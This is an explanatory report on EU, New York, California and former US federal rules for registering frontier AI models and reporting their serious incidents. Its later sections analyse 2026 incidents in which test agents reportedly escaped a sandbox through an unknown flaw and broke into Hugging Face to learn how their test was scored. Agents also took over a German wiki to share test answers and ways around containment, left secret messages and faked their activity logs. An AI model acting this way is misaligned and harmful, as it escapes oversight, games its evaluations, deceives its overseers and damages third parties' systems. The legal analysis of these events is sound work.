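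The second date is usually the earlier one, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run. If the company with the 400-billion-parameter model settles its training plan on 18 January 2027 and expects to use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, its notice is due by 1 February, possibly before the model exists.

A company that expects to stay below the threshold does not have to notify the European Commission, but the Commission tells it to keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in use. If it later plans extra training that would take the total above 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of making that plan. A company that estimates its compute at 9 × 10^24 would be wise to notify anyway, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so the actual total could be above the threshold.

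The notice can be short. The provider states the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It doesn't have to send test results or a safety plan at this stage. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs providers to file through EU SEND, a secure platform for confidential documents.

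The duty can apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trained a very large model only to decide its European customers' claims would therefore be a provider, even if those customers never used the model directly.

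### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, so raising some doubt isn't enough.

Because the notice is usually due before training, the provider may be arguing about a model it has not built. The guidelines therefore accept forecast benchmark results, such as those extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission compares the forecasts with the most advanced models at the time of the notice and also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider has a better case at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 3.6 × 10^25, particularly if the leading models at the time used many times more compute.

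A provider can't escape the tier by pointing to its model's safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone make a pathogen, training it to refuse questions about pathogens doesn't exempt the provider. In the Commission's view, the risk still exists and the refusals are part of how the provider manages it. This seems right, since users sometimes find ways around refusals, and a provider outside the tier would have no duty to keep checking that the refusals worked.

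Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also reverse its decision if it learns that the provider gave it misleading or seriously incomplete information.

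### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model itself, either under the Annex XIII criteria or because the provider failed to send a notice. The start date of the tier's duties depends on the route:

| Event | Effect on the systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP | They begin |
| The provider argues that the model is an exception | They continue while the Commission decides |
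| The Commission rejects the arguments | They continue, counted from the day the model passed the threshold |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | They end when the provider learns of the decision |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | They begin when the provider learns of the decision |
| The Commission designates a model whose provider sent no notice | They apply from the day the model passed the threshold |

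A provider gains no legal advantage by not notifying the Commission. By the time the Commission finds the model, the provider may already have been in breach of its other duties for months, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027 partly because 12,000 European businesses used it, the provider could apply from 1 September and show that only 3,000 still did. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

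A provider whose model entered the tier because of its compute gets no such review under Article 52. Its main opportunity to object is in its notice, which it files when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Searches of the Commission's website in early December 2026 found no such list, and the Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. A list may still exist. Some commercial websites claim that the Commission has published one, but those claims are unreliable without a Commission page to confirm them.

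The Commission has to respect trade secrets in the list, which is harder when developers notify it early. If it listed a model still in training, competitors would learn, months before any announcement, that the developer was spending heavily on a new model. The Commission could avoid this by adding each model on its release, though Article 52 doesn't specify when an entry is due.

Meanwhile, the public has to rely on what companies disclose. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the news site heise, that after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU. A list of top-tier models would only partly answer that question, because providers can notify the Commission of models they never release.

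### The database for high-risk systems

The EU database sometimes called the Act's "AI register" is separate from the notification process for general-purpose AI models. Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database, and Article 49 requires providers of most high-risk systems on the Annex III list to register themselves and their systems there before sale. Much of the database will be public, but entries for police, migration and border systems go in a restricted section.

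The recruitment-software company would register its CV-ranking tool in the database, where a rejected applicant could look it up. The language model inside the tool would have no entry, even if it were in the systemic-risk tier. If an exam-scoring product and a credit-scoring product also used the model, the database would list all three systems but not the model.

### Providers outside the EU

Most of the largest models come from the United States and China, where the AI Office can't easily serve documents or inspect records. Article 54 therefore requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Open models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt.

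The representative, which can be a law firm or a specialist company, works under a written mandate. It must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answer the AI Office's requests. It can also file the provider's notices through EU SEND. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This could alert the Office to violations, though a representative that depends on the provider's fees may be slow to conclude that the provider is at fault.

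A developer may need a representative even if it has never sold anything in Europe. Suppose a Canadian company supplies its model to a Brazilian toolmaker, which then sells a tool built on it in Spain. Under the guidelines, the model counts as placed on the EU market, and the Canadian company is its provider. The Canadian company can avoid this by clearly excluding use in the EU, for instance in its contract. If the toolmaker sells in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, even though it knows far less about how the model was made.

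### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a federal duty that in some ways required more than Article 52. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence.

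In January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. A company planning to start such a run in August, for example, would have had to report it by 15 April.

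The department would then have sent the company questions about its plans, its protection against theft of the model's parameters, and the results of its adversarial tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The department was interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It also wanted to know which models were reliable enough for military equipment. The Commission does not ask for any of this in its notice form, although EU providers have to document much of it later.

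The proposed rule also covered owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The department expected at most 15 companies to meet either threshold, and estimated that compliance would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

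The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalised the rule. Congress had not passed a separate statute imposing the duty, so a new president could end it by revoking the order.

### New York's filing

New York's RAISE Act partly fills this gap, though it registers companies rather than models. The duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. One based in San Francisco that offers its model nationwide would therefore have to file, but frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less would not.

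The company files the statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must include the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contact people. A privately held company lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so it might list nobody even if its founder held 30%. US securities law already makes large holdings in listed companies public, which may explain the difference.

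The law doesn't require the statement to describe any model or give its training compute, although the office can ask for further information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

The department divides the cost of administering the law among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify how to calculate them. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid share. Over a full year, the penalty would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The public list of companies that have filed may be a stronger incentive, because customers and journalists will be able to see who is missing.

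California has no such filing and relies on the documents that developers publish or send in. An official would have to use those documents and the news to work out which companies the law covers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could finish training its first model before having to publish anything about it. New York's choice of its financial regulator as the authority may matter as much as the filing itself. The law firm Jones Walker points to that regulator's reputation for enforcing cybersecurity rules aggressively.

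### What an authority gains from a register

The most practical benefit of a register is that it gives officials the name and address of a contact who is supposed to answer when a model is involved in an incident. Without one, they might spend the first day finding out which company in a corporate group is legally responsible. Contacts also help with routine supervision. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of technical discussions between the AI Office and providers before its enforcement powers began. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

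Early notice also gives an authority time to prepare. If the AI Office learns in February that a company is training a very large model for release in June, it can assign staff and ask about the planned tests while the company can still change them. New York's filing provides much less warning, because a company that has already filed can train new models without telling the state about each one.

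A missing notice is also easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, but officials first have to suspect that the model exists. The cluster reports in the 2024 proposal, which have no equivalent in Article 52, would have helped because officials would have questioned a company that had an enormous cluster but reported no training runs.

None of these filings gives a developer permission to release a model. The Commission doesn't have to reply to a notice, and the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply before training or selling the model. In China, by contrast, the authorities must accept a developer's filing before it can launch a public chatbot. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments under Article 52, it decides only that the model belongs in the lower tier, not that the model is safe, and the provider still has its ordinary duties.

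New York's law is more like a licence in that it forbids large developers to operate without a current filing, but it gives the office no safety test to apply and no express power to refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous. A company with a reckless safety policy can file its names, owners and contacts, pay its share and keep operating. Customers could easily mistake a filing for approval, since the same department licenses insurers and charters banks.

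## Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. Providers of other GPAI models have no such duty.

The reporting duty began in August 2025 and was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during evaluations. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report these events.

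### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
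- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, it sets no figure for how much property damage counts as serious harm.

The definition covers malfunctions of AI systems, but the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models. This difference often doesn't matter. Suppose an update to the 400-billion-parameter model makes the hiring tool from the earlier example reject so many women that it breaks EU equality law. The tool is an AI system that has malfunctioned, and the law it breaks protects a fundamental right. The model contributed to this serious incident, so its provider has to report it.

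The wording is harder to apply when a model does damage from inside its developer's laboratory. The developer could argue that no AI system malfunctioned, because there was only a model. But a model can't hack anything until engineers connect it to software that lets it run commands, and under Recital 97 a model with further components can become a system. A test agent would then be an AI system, even though its developer never meant to sell it.

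Signatories to the Code of Practice must report an incident if their model's involvement led to the harm, whatever product the model was in. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) of the AI Act doesn't list. The Commission's guidelines treat such breaches as serious incidents too, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that this guidance isn't binding. Signatories have therefore promised to report some events that the Act may not cover. Meta, which refused to sign, could more easily argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that causes no further harm.

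### Deadlines and contents

The Act sets no deadline in days for model providers to report serious incidents, but the Code does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises the Code's deadlines, which run from the day a signatory learns of its model's involvement in a serious incident.

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
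| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory must report a serious incident once it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even without proof. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading, while tracing a death to a model can take time.

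Signatories send up to three kinds of report:

- The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events and the model's name. It also describes the available evidence, the provider's response, and anything the provider recommends that the authorities do.
- Intermediate reports update this information every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident.
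- The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It must include an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns that the provider found in its monitoring, such as near misses.

If a provider does not yet know something required in the initial report, it notes the gap and files anyway. The AI Office gets a warning quickly but may wait much longer for the explanation. If an incident took three months to resolve, the root-cause analysis might not arrive until five months after the incident began.

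The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal, it lacks a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers can combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. They must keep their records for at least five years.

Companies may worry that a report will look like a confession. The Code therefore states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. This makes it easier to report a doubtful case, but the AI Office can still investigate what it learns from the report.

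Hennis also discusses how the Code treats near misses, a term the Act doesn't use. Signatories don't have to file an incident report for a near miss, but they must take near misses into account when they identify risks. They may also have to reassess their Framework or update a Model Report after a near miss. The AI Office receives updated Model Reports, so it might learn of a near miss that way, though later and in less detail than through an incident report.

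### High-risk systems and Article 73

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as the hiring tool. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one of its aims is to warn market surveillance authorities early about harmful patterns. These authorities are the national bodies that check products already on sale.

| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
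|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Main recipient | AI Office | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Practical start | August 2025 | December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring |

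The Commission invited comments on its draft guidance in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), expecting Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems, so providers should have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A business that uses the system, such as an employer with a hiring tool, must tell the provider about a serious incident, within 24 hours under the draft guidance.

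Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws, including those on medical devices and the digital resilience of banks. If the other law imposes an equivalent reporting duty, the provider generally needs to report an incident under Article 73 only if it breached fundamental rights.

One failure can lead to reports under both articles. Suppose the toolmaker discovers on 3 March 2028 that its hiring tool has been unlawfully rejecting women since the last model update. It must report to the national authority by 18 March. If the model's provider has signed the Code, it has 15 days to report to the AI Office after learning of its model's role, probably from the toolmaker. The two authorities would then have to compare reports to see the whole chain of events.

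The draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover GPAI models with systemic risk, according to A&O Shearman. Its examples may still influence how people read the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), since that definition also applies to these models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how OpenAI's researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. They confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access.

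The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face probably had material about the test, and broke into its systems. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the intruder took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Early accounts described this as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. No human told them to attack Hugging Face.

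Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if it realised on 16 July that its models were responsible, its initial report was due by 21 July.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the documents it received insufficient and sent a formal request for information. Hugging Face may also have had a duty to report. HSF Kramer notes that a breach of personal data is reportable under EU data protection law even if the attacker is a machine.

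### Other incidents from 2026

In the spring, OpenAI's agents had already taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers. They left about 18,000 messages there, sharing answers to test questions and ways around the barriers meant to contain them, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers published the story in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment but the Hugging Face attack as a security incident.

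News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* said that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Star quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report". The quote doesn't identify the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

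Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempt to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

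*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient too. Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

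| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office? | How well it fits the reporting categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | A cybersecurity breach under the Code; doubtful under Article 3(49) |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | News reports conflict | No clear category |
| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems | None by 18 September | Depends on whether they breached its security |
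| Anthropic's model at three organisations | Voluntary documents; no formal report mentioned | Probably a cybersecurity breach under the Code |

The victim or outside researchers made the three OpenAI incidents public. A reporting duty has little effect if a provider doesn't notice what its agents have done or decides that it wasn't serious. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

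A narrow reading is easy to defend, at least for the German wiki. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and there was no clear damage to property. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches doesn't fit well either, since anyone could edit the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes this as a gap for models that behave in unintended ways but cause no measurable harm. The episode may still have been a useful warning, since agents that share ways around their containment could do more damage elsewhere.

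The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying as a serious incident, but Fischer and Presta note that it too arguably falls outside Article 3(49). It would qualify only if the damage to Hugging Face's systems counted as serious harm to property, or if the attack breached EU duties protecting people's personal data. Both depend on details such as what the agents took and what the repairs cost.

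### The argument that tests are exempt

The Act may not apply to a model in testing, even if an event is serious enough to report. Chapter V applies only to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the definition of a GPAI model excludes research models that have not yet been placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole Act.

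Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, examines how these definitions combine and concludes that there is substantial room for dispute over whether duties such as incident reporting apply to a developer's pre-release tests. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar point about this case, since the evaluation was internal and the model it discusses was unreleased.

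Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, is more certain. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He also thinks it is a stretch to say an agent has entered service because it broke out of a laboratory.

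This reading has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, which sometimes means provoking bad behaviour. If every failed test created legal duties, a company might test less or avoid the most revealing experiments. But the exclusion makes most sense when the consequences stay inside the laboratory, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

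The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients. OpenAI planned a laboratory test and lost control of it, which doesn't fit the definition well.

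### The argument that the attack was reportable

By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July Hugging Face incident reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be.

Whether an attack must be reported could depend on which models took part. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market by July, OpenAI was its provider and had all the duties of the systemic-risk tier. The exclusion covers activity before a model's release, so OpenAI couldn't easily rely on it for a later test of the same model. The case for reporting would be weaker if only an unreleased model carried out the attack, even if it did more damage.

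Limiting the duty to released models would be odd, because unreleased models are often more capable and developers may test them with fewer safeguards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model it never released. The duty to report could therefore depend on the model that played the smaller part.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejects a broad exemption for a more general reason, MLex reports. He argues that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, but it leaves open which words in the Act make the developer a provider.

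### The Commission's position

The Commission has given several reasons why the Act can apply to unreleased models. For example, it told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Article 52 gives this some support. Its notice can be due before training starts, so Chapter V clearly imposes at least one duty before release. But if a developer never intends to sell a model, it may never become the model's provider, and the duties would apply to no one.

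The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. The guidelines' rule on internal use doesn't clearly cover a hacking test, because such a test isn't obviously essential to a product. But if OpenAI's engineers also relied on the research model to write the code behind ChatGPT, that use might place the model on the market, and OpenAI would then have the provider's duties for its tests as well. Outsiders usually can't tell how a company uses its unreleased models, so they can't predict whether those duties apply.

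Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a third justification in October. According to Bot Mutiny, the official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but said it can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official believed had happened at Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

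The comparison explains why an authority would want to know about the escape, but is less convincing as a reading of the Act. Agents that break into a company's servers aren't supplying it with a model commercially, as "placing on the market" requires. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, draws a parallel with EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant a product to leave their hands. An AI developer could make a similar argument about an escaped agent, though Gori asks whether it should be enough for a company to say that it didn't want this to happen.

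The Commission's position is strongest for a model already on the EU market and for an unreleased model that the company also uses to run its products. It is weakest for a pure research model that escapes from a test, where the text of the Act favours the exemption even though the danger to outsiders may be greater.

### Wording that would settle it

The Commission could revise its guidelines fairly quickly, but a binding answer would have to wait until a suitable case reached the Court of Justice. The most reliable solution would be for the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Lagodinsky accepts that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models.

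Changing Article 2(8) alone would not be enough, because a developer that had placed nothing on the market would still not be a provider. Huxiu suggests that the law may come to recognise a "quasi-provider", a company with duties for a model it is still training or testing. The legislators could limit this idea to reporting, with a new sentence in Article 55 along these lines:

*Point (c) also applies to any person that trains or tests a model above the threshold in Article 51, whether or not that person places it on the market, if the model causes an incident affecting persons or computer systems in the Union outside that person's control. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) do not exclude such a model for this purpose.*

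Developers could still run risky tests in private without taking on the rest of Chapter V, and would have to report only when a test harmed someone outside the organization. A British laboratory that sells nothing in the EU would also have to report if its AI agents broke into a German company.

Article 3(49) needs two smaller changes. It should refer to an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", and list serious cybersecurity breaches among the harms. The duty would then match the Code and also apply to companies that haven't signed it.

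These amendments would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. They would cover the Anthropic incident if any of the three organisations had affected systems or people in the EU. Whether they would cover the RubyGems incident would still depend on what the agents did there, and the German wiki incident would probably remain outside the reporting duty.

To include events like the wiki, the definition would also have to cover a model that evades its developer's controls and acts on outside systems without permission, even if it does no measurable damage. Companies might then flood the AI Office with trivial cases, such as an agent opening a web page it should have left alone. Arnold and Llerena, writing about American law, suggest that periodic reports could cover less urgent events. The EU could similarly require a short summary of these events every three months and keep the two-to-fifteen-day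 deadlines for actual harm.

The legislators could also settle the dispute in the developers' favour by stating that no Chapter V duty applies before release, even after an escape. Victims and authorities would then have to rely on data protection, liability and criminal law, or on the developer's goodwill. Fischer and Presta give an example of reliance on goodwill from outside the EU. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

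## Reporting safety incidents in the United States

Frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California since 1 January 2026. New York's law, which takes effect a year later, lists the same incidents but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting them. The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of California's list, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

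### California's four kinds of incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
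- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception category excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. It is also the only category that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm.

SB 53 sets a very high bar for harm from a catastrophic risk, reserving that term for mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, which doesn't include a fall in a company's share price. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days.

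All frontier developers, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must report safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them, though only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to analyze the cause. Developers who learn more later may amend their report but don't have to.

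If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is shorter, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police or another public safety agency, and it doesn't have to be Cal OES.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, which leaves a gap. Suppose a developer discovers that thieves have taken its model and plan to use it to disable a hospital's equipment. Because nobody has been harmed yet, the theft isn't a critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. SB 53 therefore doesn't oblige the developer to call the police, though a responsible developer would.

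Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The early annual reports may be vague, because so few companies train frontier models that a useful description of a single incident could easily identify the developer.

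### New York's 72 hours

The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's four categories almost word for word. It also has the same 24-hour rule and requires the same four pieces of information. The ordinary deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March.

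In New York, developers report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The state also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The office can recommend changes to the law in its annual summaries, which are due from January 2028. It can also make rules requiring more information after an incident, which could make up for the lack of detail in the initial report.

Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the other two share any weakness in California's definition.

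### No general federal duty

No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only narrower measures and proposals as of July 2025. White House memoranda from 2024 had required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, and bills in Congress would have set up or explored voluntary reporting. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

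KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had talked to law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Other laws may apply to an incident for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the victim of the attack, not the developer of the model.

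Under both state laws, if a future federal law or guidance document sets reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, the state office can let developers follow those standards instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't require one, so Cal OES might have to rely on federal officials to tell it about an incident in California.

### The Hugging Face attack under three regimes

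The table assumes that OpenAI realised on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that its own agents were responsible.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four critical safety incidents | The same four | A serious incident, which under the Code includes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Covered? | No, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception category | Law not yet in force; the same doubts would apply | Yes under the Code; disputed under the AI Act |
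| Deadline if covered | 15 days (31 July) | 72 hours (19 July) | 5 days under the Code (21 July) |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Publicity | Confidential; anonymised annual report | Confidential; anonymised annual report | No duty to publish the report |

Three of California's categories are easy to rule out. The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

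The remaining part of the definition is deception, which Arnold and Llerena think is arguably met. The law's exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

They were less sure in July that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public evidence didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later investigation strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to get around monitoring.

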